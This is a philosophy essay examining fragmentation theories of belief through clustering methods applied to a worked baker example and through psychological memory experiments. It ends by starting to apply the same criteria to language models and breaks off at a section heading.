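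Psychologists do use "activation" informatively, because they try to discover what causes it. We could add their findings about cues, recency and practice to the law. Norby replies that we can already use these findings to predict when a belief is likely to guide behaviour, so we don't need fragments. He adds that psychologists may mean something else by "activation". In their usage, knowledge can be active without affecting what a person does next, so a law linking activation in that sense to behaviour would be false.

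### The man with the gold tooth

A fragmentationist could retreat to the weaker claim that anyone who believes *p* will behave as if *p* is true in some circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of people who don't believe *p*. He uses Stalnaker's notion of acceptance, which includes treating something as true for a particular purpose without believing it. Suppose someone tells you, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You know the tooth isn't gold, but you don't correct him because you want to keep the conversation moving, so in some circumstances you behave as if the tooth is gold.

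On the classical view of belief, people act on their beliefs across a wide range of circumstances, which distinguishes believing something from going along with a remark. Norby admits that the classical view offers no account of the Magellan case.

The fragmentationist can reply that while you go along with the remark, your belief that the tooth isn't gold still guides you. If the speaker asks you to help find the thief, you won't search the crowd for a gold tooth. Lewis, on the train, has no second belief guiding him about which way the tracks run. So perhaps a belief is active only if it guides everything relevant that the person is doing, including sincere answers to direct questions. This would distinguish Lewis from someone who merely accepts something, but it doesn't work for Ron, whose sincere answers conflict with the way he is playing.

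Another option is to look at causes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that perception can cause beliefs and that beliefs can enter into inferences. You go along with the gold tooth out of politeness, not because of anything you saw. Norby anticipates such conditions and thinks they miss the difference in what belief does. He may be right, but someone who only wants to know which beliefs share a fragment can borrow an account of belief from elsewhere. The objection is more serious for those who want fragments to explain what believing is.

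### Beliefs that come in batches

The charge that the law is empty is easier to answer, because it concerns one belief at a time. Suppose a fragment contains *p*, *q* and *r*. The co-activation criterion then requires that someone acting on *p* will probably also act on *q* and *r* when they are relevant. That could easily be false, so it isn't trivial in the way it's trivial that someone acting on all three is acting on *p*.

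In a related reply, Elga and Rayo argue that a theory can explain facts by showing that they are instances of patterns, and that access tables do this as long as their conditions aren't too fine-grained.

How useful a pattern is depends on how many facts it covers. Suppose we want to record which of a person's 40 beliefs guide her on each of 1,000 occasions. A full list has 40,000 entries. If her beliefs fall into four groups, and exactly one whole group is active on each occasion, we need only 1,040 entries, 40 for the group each belief belongs to and 1,000 for the group active on each occasion. If we then see one belief guiding her on a new occasion, we can predict that about nine others are active too.

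A short summary can do more than redescribe past observations, even if, as Norby might say, it isn't a cause. Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses to predict where Mars would be long before Newton explained why planets follow them. A better objection is that the groups might not exist. If every belief has its own set of cues, as Norby's point about octopuses and spiders suggests, a description in terms of groups will need nearly as many groups as beliefs, so it will be no simpler than describing each belief separately. His observation about memory is therefore more damaging here than his argument about the meaning of "active".

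Bendaña and Mandelbaum do offer a reason to expect beliefs to activate in groups. If someone asks you for a needlessly pretentious synonym and you come up with "pusillanimous", a word you learned in Bar Bert, they predict that everything else you learned there becomes active too. That would include the café's opening hours, which have nothing to do with the question. A cue for one belief would then activate another through the fragment they share. A law like this includes real activation conditions but still needs fragments.

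They also mention semantic priming as a difficulty. One word makes related words easier to process, which seems to suggest a central store of concepts that isn't fragmented, although they think there may be other ways to understand it. If "pusillanimous" brought back "timid" much more readily than the opening hours, association by meaning would explain more of the recall than the café does.

Another answer to the charge of triviality is to limit how many fragments a theorist may use. Fleisher's *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* does this by tying fragments to tasks of evaluating theories.

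Fleisher's main example is Einstein, who knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before he formulated general relativity. On a standard Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability. Evidence that is already certain can't do this, so the anomaly seems unable to support relativity, though physicists consider it important evidence. Fleisher therefore gives Einstein a separate fragment for evaluating relativity, in which the anomaly isn't yet certain, while other fragments keep it at probability 1. He thinks we can recognise when someone is evaluating a theory. That seems fair for Einstein, but most everyday activities are harder to identify than evaluating a theory.

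### Toribio on implicit bias

The philosopher Josefa Toribio presents fragmentationists with a similar dilemma. *How Memory Shapes Implicit Attitudes* describes implicit attitudes as automatic, emotionally charged states that operate below awareness and often conflict with people's explicit beliefs. For example, people who sincerely favour equality may still take longer to identify women as scientists. A fragmentationist would put their egalitarian beliefs in one fragment and the bias in another.

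According to *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind*, whether assigning a bias to its own fragment explains anything depends on what beliefs are. If beliefs are dispositions, it only restates that people sometimes act on the bias and sometimes don't. If they are stored representations, which ones a person can access explains the behaviour, so fragments are unnecessary. Toribio prefers an account without fragments, in which the relevant representations involve feeling and depend on context.

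Toribio's objection about stored representations seems right if access varies from one belief to the next, but it's less convincing if several beliefs become accessible or inaccessible together. Suppose that whenever a manager is slow to think of women as scientists, he also misremembers which of his staff have children and overestimates how often they are late. Suppose too that no single prejudice explains these lapses, since it would then explain the pattern without a fragment. If the lapses occur together, a list of when each piece of information is accessible would leave out the most interesting fact about him, which is that they do. If they occur independently, Toribio is right that there is nothing to describe beyond access.

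### Four beliefs about an oven

Whether beliefs come in batches looks like a question for statistics. Imagine a baker with four beliefs:

- rye bread needs a long bake (*a*);
- the oven runs hot (*b*);
- the oven uses a lot of electricity (*c*);
- electricity is cheaper at night (*d*).

Suppose someone manages to record which of them guide him on 23 occasions:

| Active beliefs | Number of occasions |
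|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 6 |
| *c* and *d* | 6 |
| *b* and *c* | 4 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 2 |
| *b*, *c* and *d* | 2 |
| All four | 1 |
| *a* alone | 1 |
| *d* alone | 1 |

To get a co-activation rate for two beliefs, take whichever is active less often and find the share of its occasions on which the other is active too. For example, *a* is active on ten occasions and *b* is active on nine of those, so their rate is 0.9. The full set is:

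| | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *b* | – | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *c* | – | – | 0.9 |

Two beliefs count as connected here if their rate is at least 0.5. Single linkage, a common statistical method, joins two groups whenever their closest pair is connected. It joins *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, then joins the two pairs because *b* and *c* are connected. The baker therefore has one fragment, although *a* and *d* have guided him together only once.

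Another method, complete linkage, starts with the closest pairs but joins two groups only if every pair across them is connected. It stops at {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, so the baker has two fragments. If we let fragments overlap and count every set whose members are all connected to each other and that isn't part of a larger such set, he has three, because {*b*, *c*} also qualifies.

The threshold matters as well:

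| Rate required | Fragments by closest pair | Fragments by every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 1 | 1 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Above 0.9 | 4 | 4 |

The result also depends on how we define the rate. We could instead divide the number of occasions on which both beliefs are active by the number on which at least one is. The rate is then 9/16, or about 0.56, for *a* and *b*, and 9/21, or about 0.43, for *b* and *c*. With the threshold still at 0.5, both methods now give two fragments for the same 23 occasions.

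Either way, a single rate for each pair hides the one-way links that Norby mentions. When *a* is active, *b* is active nine times in ten, but when *b* is active, *a* is active only nine times in fifteen. The baker almost always thinks about his oven when he thinks about rye, but he often thinks about his oven without thinking about rye.

Lewis's beliefs about Princeton are an even harder case for these methods. Suppose N and P always guide him together on the train, E and P always guide him together on Nassau Street, and N and E never do. Joining groups by their closest pair puts all three beliefs in one inconsistent fragment. Requiring every pair in a fragment to be connected allows P to be grouped with N or with E, with nothing to favour either, and both choices leave one fragment without P, which he uses in both places. Only a method that lets fragments overlap gives the two that Lewis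 described.

### Modularity and the baker's hobby

Researchers who study networks have a way to look for groups without setting a threshold. They score each possible division by its modularity and choose the division with the highest score. As Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it, the score is

Q = Σ [*l*ₛ/L − (*d*ₛ/2L)²]

where the sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the whole network, *l*ₛ is the number inside group *s*, and *d*ₛ is the total number of link-ends attached to its members. The fraction *l*ₛ/L is the share of links that fall inside the group. The squared term is the share we would expect there if the links were placed at random, with each member keeping the number it has. A group adds to the score when it has more internal links than chance would give it.

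For beliefs, we can use the co-activation rates as the weights of the links and add up weights instead of counting. The baker's six rates (by the definition that gave 0.9 for *a* and *b*) add up to 3.1. Dividing his beliefs into {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} gives

Q = 2 × [0.9/3.1 − (3.1/6.2)²] ≈ 0.08

and a single group always scores 0. No other division does better than 0.08, so the baker has two fragments.

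Then he takes up fishing and learns that trout feed at dusk and that the river is low in August. These two beliefs guide him together at a rate of 0.9, and never alongside anything about the bakery. The weights now add up to 4.0. Keeping the bakery beliefs in two pairs, with the fishing beliefs as a third, gives a score of about 0.324, but putting all four bakery beliefs in one group and the fishing beliefs in another gives about 0.349. So his beliefs about rye and cheap electricity now share a fragment, though he uses them just as he did before.

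If we accept this result, whether two beliefs share a fragment depends on everything else the person thinks about, not only on the two beliefs. Rye bread and electricity bills do belong together compared with trout, and a person with wider interests might reasonably have broader groups. But if a criterion for whether the baker connects rye with electricity depends on his hobbies, it seems to be measuring something else.

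Fortunato and Barthélemy show that the problem is general. Suppose 150 beliefs form 30 groups of five, arranged in a ring. Within each group, every belief is linked to every other, and a single link joins each group to the next. The groups are clearly distinct, but treating each one as separate scores 0.876, while merging neighbouring groups into pairs scores 0.888. With only 20 groups, keeping them separate would score higher.

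They call this modularity's resolution limit. If two groups share one link and each has one link to the rest of the network, merging them raises modularity when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the total number of links in the network. The ring has 330 links, so the limit is about 13, and each group has ten. Groups with more links between them can be merged even when they are much larger.

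Real networks behave similarly. In a network of 67 people and their positive feelings about one another, the division with the best score had ten groups, but a search within those groups found 21 smaller ones that also met the definition of a module. The same kind of search in the network of nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* raised the count from four groups to 15. Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that scores of this kind should probably be used only to compare divisions with the same number of groups, so the scores are of little help in finding out how many fragments a person has.

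One attempted repair adds a parameter that can be adjusted towards smaller or larger groups. In *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) found that low settings tend to merge small groups and high settings tend to split large ones. When groups vary a lot in size, no setting avoids both errors, even where other methods find the groups easily. Fragments would surely vary in size, since a baker knows far more about baking than about a town he once visited.

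Weighted links are more promising, and *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) reports better results with them. But weights alone aren't enough, because the baker's rates are already weights and his groups still merge.

### Kleinberg's theorem

Perhaps someone will invent a better method. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have three properties that all look reasonable. He considers any rule that takes the distances between some items and returns a partition of them. For beliefs, the distance could be 1 minus the co-activation rate, so that beliefs usually active together are close. The properties are:

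- **Scale-invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness:** for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** moving members of the same group closer together, and members of different groups further apart, doesn't change the groups.

A short proof needs only two partitions. By richness, some set of distances puts all the items in one group, and another set puts each item in its own group. Take the distances that keep every item separate and shrink them all by the same factor, until each is smaller than the smallest distance in the set that produced one group. By scale-invariance, the items are still separate. But moving the members of the single group closer together could also produce these distances, so by consistency the items are all in one group, which is a contradiction.

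Kleinberg also shows that single linkage can satisfy any two of the properties, depending on when it stops. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency. Stopping at a fixed distance, as in the baker example, where beliefs needed a rate of at least 0.5, violates only scale-invariance.

For beliefs, scale-invariance is probably the right property to give up. It makes sense for distances between towns, because switching from miles to kilometres shouldn't redraw a region. But a co-activation rate has no units, so its absolute value is meaningful, and a theorist can reasonably treat a rate of nine in ten differently from one in ten. Kleinberg's theorem therefore doesn't rule out sorting beliefs into fragments by co-activation. The theorem doesn't apply to sorting by a fixed threshold, though someone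 still has to choose the threshold.

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply differently. They think the impossibility comes largely from asking for a rule that returns one best partition. Moving members of a group closer together shouldn't make that grouping worse, but it may make another grouping better still. In their example, six clear groups move into three clusters of two, and the division into three becomes more natural. They therefore propose scoring partitions and requiring only that such changes never lower the original partition's score. All three properties are then compatible, and several natural measures satisfy them.

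One of their measures works well for the baker. A partition's score is the longest step needed to get between two members of the same group, moving only through that group, divided by the shortest distance between members of different groups. Lower scores are better. The partition into {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} scores 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, while moving *c* in with *a* and *b* raises the score to 0.4/0.1 = 4.

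But the measure gives no score to a single group, since there is no distance between groups to divide by. Ackerman and Ben-David's richness requirement also excludes the partition with one group and the partition that keeps every item separate. So we can use the measure to find the best way to divide the baker's beliefs if they are divided, but not to find out whether they are. Ackerman and Ben-David also say that there is no independent definition of clustering to check their axioms against, so they rely on examples that clearly should or shouldn't count. Philosophers are in much the same position with fragments.

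The choice of method matters most when the rates are spread out. If *a* and *b* always guided the baker together, so did *c* and *d*, and no belief from one pair was ever active with one from the other, then single linkage, complete linkage and modularity would all find two fragments, even after he took up fishing. The answer depends on the method here because on nine occasions he thought about both the oven's heat and its electricity bill.

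## What experiments on human memory show about boundaries between beliefs

Experiments could show whether real people's beliefs fall into such clean groups. Psychologists have run many relevant experiments, though few psychologists were looking for fragments. They studied how people learn rules, take in corrections, lose fears or guess at facts, and most of their experiments test only one criterion.

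### Two predictions for one fire

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how bush fires would spread. Fire tends to run uphill and with the wind, so the problems are hard when the wind blows down the slope. In their second experiment, they also varied whether the fire was one that crews had to bring under control or a back-burn, which firefighters light in the path of a larger fire to starve it of fuel.

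The same physics governs a fire whether crews lit it as a back-burn or are trying to put it out. Yet with slope and wind unchanged, the experts expected a back-burn to spread uphill against the wind and a fire being fought to spread downhill with the wind. Novices' predictions didn't depend on context in this way. The experts' habit probably helps them at work, because crews light back-burns only in light winds, when slope matters more, and most of the fires they fight burn in strong winds.

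By the access criterion, the experts had one rule available for back-burns and another for other fires. But the single conditional belief "for back-burns go by the slope, otherwise by the wind" would produce the same predictions. An expert who believed that could presumably say so if asked. An expert who insisted that the kind of fire makes no difference, but kept predicting as before, would be a much better example of fragmentation.

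Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, looked for the same pattern in the laboratory. People learned to sort rectangles into two categories, separated by two boundaries, using each rectangle's height and the position of a bar inside it. A rectangle's colour didn't predict its category, but it did indicate which boundary mattered for the training examples. Many participants came to use a different rule for each colour, and sorted the same new rectangle differently when its colour changed. What they had learned about rectangles of one colour had no effect on how they judged rectangles of the other colour.

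Yang and Lewandowsky couldn't reproduce this with a model that classifies each new item by its similarity to remembered examples. They turned to a mixture-of-experts model, which holds several rules and learns when to use each. In a simple version with two rules, the probability that someone puts item *x* in category A in context *c* is

P(A | *x*, *c*) = *g*(*c*) × P₁(A | *x*) + [1 − *g*(*c*)] × P₂(A | *x*)

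where *g*(*c*) is the weight of the first rule in that context. Suppose the rules give a rectangle probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. If the first rule has a weight of 0.95 in red and 0.05 in green, the person answers "A" about 87 percent of the time in red and 24 percent in green. If both weights are 0.5, the answer is "A" 55 percent of the time in either colour. Anything in between is possible, so a boundary of this kind comes in degrees.

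People also differ in whether they have such a boundary. Little and Lewandowsky (2006), in *Knowledge Partitioning in Multiple Cue Probability Learning*, ran two experiments with 20 people each, in which a figure's shading predicted its category imperfectly and its colour was irrelevant. Among those who learned the task accurately, nine in the first experiment and six in the second applied opposite rules to the two colours. Another ten in the first and six in the second ignored colour, so an average across all of them would match neither group.

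In most of this research, each person seems to settle on one strategy. But when Yang and Lee asked people to predict the position of a moving target, in *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, they found that the same participant might rely on context in one test phase and not in another. If that is common, an experimenter who tests someone once may find a boundary that would be gone the next time.

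### A correction that people remember and don't use

In experiments on corrections, people learn that something they have read is false, whereas the experts never had to consider their two predictions together. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students 13 messages about a warehouse fire. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read in the next message that the closet had been empty, and the other read this in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that it was empty. All the students later answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

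| | Corrected at once | Corrected later | Never told of the materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average references to the paint or gas | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Average inferences that fit careless storage | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Share who recalled the correction | 90.9% | 100% | – |

Most of the students could report that the closet had been empty, but as a group they still explained the fire by what was supposedly in it. Leaving out the few who forgot the correction didn't change this pattern.

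This looks like a failure of joint use. Students could recall the correction when asked about corrections, but they didn't use it to explain the explosions. Still, group averages can't show how many students both recalled the correction and used the retracted claim. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) counted people who did both. In an online version with 365 people, 23 to 28 percent of each corrected group recalled the correction and used the retracted claim at least once. In a second experiment, with about 20 people per condition, the figure was 50 to 81 percent for the fire story, but only 18 to 25 percent for a van crash story with the same structure.

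If the two kinds of question opened different fragments, it's hard to see why the van crash should be so different. The group that got the correction immediately is an even bigger problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory. These students read the claim and its correction one after the other in the same room, and both were about the same closet. By the theory's rule for opening fragments, both should have gone into one fragment, where the conflict should have triggered a revision.

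Psychologists have other explanations. People may retrieve the claim without the correction, or they may have built a mental model of the fire around the gas cylinders and have nothing to put in their place. The second explanation fits the findings in Johnson and Seifert (1994), *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, the fuller report of this research. Students used the discredited claim when it supplied a cause, but not when they had come across it in passing, and they relied on it less when given another plausible cause. Connor Desai and Reimers add that readers may not trust the correction more than the original report. In that case, a student who mentions gas cylinders is just unsure what happened.

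Prompts also help people use corrections. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study, found that repeating the original claim alongside its retraction reduced the claim's later influence. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that warning people about the effect weakened it, and that also giving them an alternative cause weakened it further without removing it. We would expect these results if people fail to use a correction partly because they have trouble accessing it, though a prompt might equally make them try harder to build a new account of the fire.

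### Lists that leak one way

The fire studies each take place in one session, so they can't show whether a change of place keeps information separate. Hupbach and colleagues tested this in *Reconsolidation of Episodic Memories* (2007). Students learned a set of 20 household objects on one day and a different set two days later. Before learning the second set, some students returned to the same room and the same experimenter, who reminded them of the first session without going over the objects. The others learned the second set in a new room with a new experimenter.

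Two days later, all the students tried to recall the first set. The reminded students mixed in objects from the second set at a rate of roughly 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the others. When Hupbach and colleagues asked for the second set instead, students didn't mix in objects from the first. The mixing also didn't appear when students recalled the first set right after learning the second.

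"Shares a fragment with" is a symmetric relation, so it can't by itself describe a leak that runs one way, but access rows can. A cup from the second set is on the rows for both "recall the first set" and "recall the second set", while a spoon from the first set is only on the row for "recall the first set". Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that the reminder opened the old fragment and that extra copies of some of the new objects went into it.

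A follow-up, *The Dynamics of Memory* (Hupbach and colleagues 2008), fits their theory very well. Being in the original room was both necessary and sufficient for the mixing. In a new room, students seemed to form a separate memory. But when Hupbach, Gomez and Nadel (2011) tested young children at home, the place alone did not have this effect, so a room may matter less once it is familiar. That would be a difficulty for a theory on which a regular at a café keeps adding to the fragment tied to the café.

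New objects can also intrude into recall of the first set when all the memories are in a single store, without copies or a barrier between the lists. Sederberg and colleagues (2011) simulated this in *Human Memory Reconsolidation Can Be Explained Using the Temporal Context Model*, using a model that links each item to whatever context is in mind during learning. When a student returns to the old room, the first session is partly in mind, so the new objects become linked to both sessions, while the old objects are linked only to the first. Thinking of the first session therefore brings back objects from both sets, but thinking of the second brings back mainly the new objects.

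The same choice of explanations arises for fears and habits. If a dog learns in one place that a bell means food, and then hears the bell without food in a second place until it stops salivating, it will salivate again when it hears the bell back in the first place. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take such returns as evidence for copies, since the first fragment would be inactive during the second round of learning and so keep the old association. They cite experiments in which a learned association came back after as many as 160 extinction trials. In these trials, the signal appears without whatever it used to predict. The association can also return just because time has passed.

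*Return of Fear in a Human Differential Conditioning Paradigm* (Vansteenwegen and colleagues, 2005) found the effect in people by switching the room lights on or off between phases. Participants who learned a fear under one kind of lighting and lost it under the other showed it again when the first lighting returned, but those who had the same lighting throughout didn't.

Mark Bouton explains this by proposing that a person or animal learns two lessons about the same signal. The bell comes to mean both "food" and "no food", and the setting helps select the meaning, as context does for an ambiguous word. The second lesson depends more on its setting than the first does, so the old response can return even in a third place where neither lesson happened. A theory of fragments doesn't obviously predict this return. A person or dog entering a new place should open a new, empty fragment. If they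 then search the most recently active fragment, they should find the lesson that the bell no longer means food.

### Words learned underwater

The best-known demonstration that memory depends on place used scuba divers. Godden and Baddeley reported it in *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments* (1975). Sixteen divers heard lists of 36 words either on land or underwater and later wrote down what they could remember, in the same environment or the other one. Each diver did all four combinations. The average numbers of words they recalled were:

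| | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

This result bears on the access criterion, but even here the boundary is far from sharp. When tested in a different environment from the one where they had learned the words, the divers still recalled about two-thirds as many as when tested in the same one. Giving each word an access profile would again require a cut-off for how likely recall must be to count as access.

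Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, repeated the study with 16 divers in Amsterdam and found no significant effect of matching the environments for learning and recall (*p* = 0.163). Divers who had learned words underwater recalled more of them on land than underwater. Murre (2022), in an addendum, reanalysed the data with a more suitable method and reached the same conclusion. A database of replications kept by FORRT, a project on reproducible research, lists no other attempt to replicate the experiment.

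Godden and Baddeley's divers went down about seven metres in cold open water off Scotland over four days, while Murre's used a heated pool 1.8 metres deep and did all four conditions in about an hour and a half, with a television crew filming. In Murre's study, the pool and its edge may have been too similar, and words from earlier lists may have interfered with recall of later ones.

Murre thought 16 divers would be enough because he calculated that the original effect was at least 2.7 standard deviations. But he also notes that effects of place on free recall are usually about 0.25. If that means a quarter of the standard deviation of the differences within each person, a study of 16 divers would have only about a 15 percent chance of detecting such an effect, and a good test would need nearly 130. So the failed replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original,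 but only weak evidence against one of the usual size.

An effect of ordinary size would be a poor basis for dividing beliefs into fragments. If two groups' scores are normally distributed and their averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, a random member of the better group outscores a random member of the other only about 57 percent of the time. Moving to a different place seems more like changing one of the many retrieval cues that Norby describes than like switching from one fragment to another.

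### Asking the same person twice

People give different answers to the same question even without a change of place. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people online to guess eight facts, such as the percentage of the world's airports in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without advance warning. Half the people gave it immediately and half three weeks later.

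In Vul and Pashler's study, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging cut the error of the first guess by about 6.5 percent when the second guess came immediately and by about 16 percent when it came three weeks later. *Measuring the Crowd Within Again* (Steegen and colleagues, 2014), a preregistered replication, found a benefit in both conditions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention Vul and Pashler's study when they suggest that the same test might reach different fragments on different occasions.

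Arithmetic accounts for much of the benefit. If the errors of two guesses are *x* and *y*, then

((*x* + *y*)/2)² = (*x*² + *y*²)/2 − ((*x* − *y*)/2)²

Suppose the true figure is 30 percent and someone guesses 40 and then 10. The squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The average guess is 25, and its squared error is 25. The difference of 225 is the square of half the gap between the guesses, so whenever two guesses differ, their average always has a smaller squared error than the two guesses have on average. The discovery was that averaging also beat people's first guesses, which were better than their second ones. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that result, but it shows only that the second guess added something to the first.

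Random sampling from one store of beliefs would be enough to explain why a second guess adds more after a delay. Someone might know a dozen relevant things about airports and think of three or four each time they guess. Right after the first guess, the same few are still in mind, so the second guess adds little. Three weeks later they have faded, and the person recalls a new sample. Hourihan and Benjamin (2010), in *Smaller Is Better*, found that people with shorter memory spans gained more from averaging their guesses. That fits the sampling account, since smaller samples differ more from each other.

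Separate fragments would produce a different pattern of answers. Suppose a person has one body of information that suggests 20 percent and another that suggests 40. If we asked her the same question ten times, five at work and five at home, her answers should cluster around those two numbers and depend on where she was. If she were sampling randomly from one store, her answers should spread over the whole range in both places. Two guesses per person aren't enough to distinguish these patterns, so the finding doesn't require us to posit separate fragments.

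### What a double dissociation proves

Brain damage can produce much sharper differences than a change of room. In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on one task and well on another, which might only mean that the first task is harder. In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the reverse. If each patient does better than the other on one task, it can't be that both tasks draw on one resource, with less of it always making both worse, because the patient with less would then do no better than the other on either task.

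Neuropsychologists have found that brain damage can impair knowledge of some kinds of things more than others. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes patients recovering from a brain infection who had lost much of their knowledge of living things. One of them, J.B.R., could identify about 90 percent of pictures of objects but only 6 percent of pictures of living things. *Category Specific Access Dysphasia* (Warrington and McCarthy, 1983) describes a patient, V.E.R., who did better with animals, flowers and foods than with objects. These cases are consistent with the brain having one store for living things and another for objects, but they don't prove it.

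A single store with two indexes would explain the results just as well. A telephone directory, for example, might have an index of names and an index of apartments. If a reader lost four-fifths of the name index, they could look up where only a fifth of the residents live, but they could still look up who lives in any given apartment. Losing four-fifths of the apartment index instead would reverse the results. In both cases, all the entries would remain in one place.

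The division between knowledge of living things and knowledge of objects might also be one of format. In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) built a network with one set of units for visual information and another for functional information, meaning what things do or are for. It had no separate units for living things and objects. They based the proportions of visual and functional features on dictionary definitions, which had nearly eight visual features for every functional one for living things, but only about 1.4 for objects. Damaging the visual units therefore impaired the network's knowledge of living things most, and damaging the functional units impaired its knowledge of objects.

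Another doubt about V.E.R.'s case is that she may have had trouble accessing information rather than having lost it, as the word "access" in the case report's title suggests. She did better when the experimenter left more time between questions, so at least some of the information was still there. Neuropsychologists have proposed signs for distinguishing lost information from blocked access. A patient should fail every time on an item that is gone from storage, but only some of the time on an item that is stored but hard to access. Bendaña and Mandelbaum said they had no idea what evidence could distinguish poor organisation from poor search, and these signs are at least a start. But a faded memory could also produce occasional failures, and Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the Distinction between Deficits of Access and Deficits of Storage*, objected that such signs follow only from a specific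 theory of how storage and access work.

Surgery that cuts the connections between the hemispheres provides more direct evidence for two separate places where information is stored. In the classic pattern, a person can name only what appears on the right and can use the left hand only for what appears on the left. The patient who said "shovel" and reached for a chicken is an example. This is a double dissociation within one person, and in this case we know that the surgery caused it.

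*Split Brain* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) reports that two patients could detect things on either side of their visual field and identify them well above chance, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they couldn't compare things across the two sides. Because what they saw on both sides was available for the same responses, the access criterion favours a single fragment, while the joint-use criterion gives two. Volz and Gazzaniga (2017), in *Interaction in Isolation*, suggested that one hemisphere may pass hints to the other through small movements or pathways that the surgeons left intact. Even if so, a few hints were enough for naming but not for comparing, so the two criteria still give different answers.

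### Several criteria in the same people

If fragments are real divisions in the mind, a boundary found by one criterion should reappear under the others in the same people. The most important experiment would test this, and Pinto's study of split-brain patients is perhaps the nearest thing to it. Its result suggests that the boundary may not reappear, but the study covers two people with an unusual operation, and it tested what they saw rather than what they believed. No published experiment seems to have measured access, joint use, storage and co-activation for the same beliefs in the same healthy people.

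A few studies relate two of the criteria. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* added a spatial boundary to a report that contained a retraction. A spatial boundary is a change of place, which tends to make people treat what follows as a new event. If such boundaries also limited which information people use together, participants should have found it harder to combine the retraction with the rest of the report. The study found no sign of this, though its results don't rule out a small effect.

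*Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity* compares what each participant could recall with how they behaved. Participants learned three sets of responses to stimuli. In the second experiment, 34 of the 49 people could recall all three sets afterwards, but only 19 of those 34 could also recall which background cues had gone with which set. Only these 19 adjusted faster when a familiar set came with its old cues than when it came with different ones, so what people could report about the cues matched how they had used them. But both measures concern access, one through recollection and the other through behaviour, and neither shows whether anyone could combine two of the sets in one piece of reasoning.

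The fire experts would make good subjects for a fuller test:

| Criterion | What to do | Evidence of a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ask about each kind of fire separately | Opposite predictions for the same wind and slope |
| Joint use | Show both kinds side by side on one hill and ask for a single explanation of how they will spread | The expert uses either rule alone but can't weigh them together |
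| Storage | Correct predictions about back-burns only, then test the other kind | The other predictions don't change |
| Co-activation | Record which rules guide the expert over many fires | The two rules rarely guide the same decision |

Experts should answer the separate questions first, because the joint question might lead them to merge the rules. The same experts also have to do every part, because the totals could be the same whether or not the two boundaries occur in the same people. If 30 of 60 experts show a boundary of access and 30 show a boundary of joint use, the two groups could be identical or have no overlap.

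Testing one pair of rules per person also isn't enough, because two criteria can easily agree about a single pair by luck. Suppose we test six beliefs, and each criterion divides them into two groups of three. There are ten possible divisions, so two unrelated criteria would match perfectly in one person out of ten. Otherwise, they would still agree about seven of the 15 pairs of beliefs, which might look like a partial success. With ten beliefs in two groups of five, there are 126 possible divisions, and a perfect match in even a few people would be hard to attribute to chance.

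## Applying the criteria to what language models say and do

A language model may be a better subject than a fire expert for testing the same information by several criteria. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. When someone enters a prompt, the program uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is. It picks one, adds it to the prompt and repeats until the answer is complete.

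A prompt works as an elicitation condition, and an experimenter can repeat exactly the same prompt a thousand times, which would be impractical with a person. Asking Lewis a question that needs two of his beliefs at once might merge the fragments the question was supposed to test. Answering such a question doesn't change a model's weights, so the model is the same as before when the next conversation starts.

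The drawback is the number of possible prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten pieces. Rewording a question can change the answer, so the grain problem is much worse than it was for people. A prompt can also give the model information instead of eliciting what it already had, and the experimenter has to work out which happened.

Whether models have beliefs at all is disputed. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it at least plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that researchers' ways of measuring them may not track the truth. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats the answer to a prompt as a measurement of a belief, not as the belief itself. It concludes that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps predict what they do, at least in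 the decision problems it covers. Most of the tests below require only that a model have information that guides its output, which is a weaker condition than having beliefs.

### The composer of *Abyssal Melodies*

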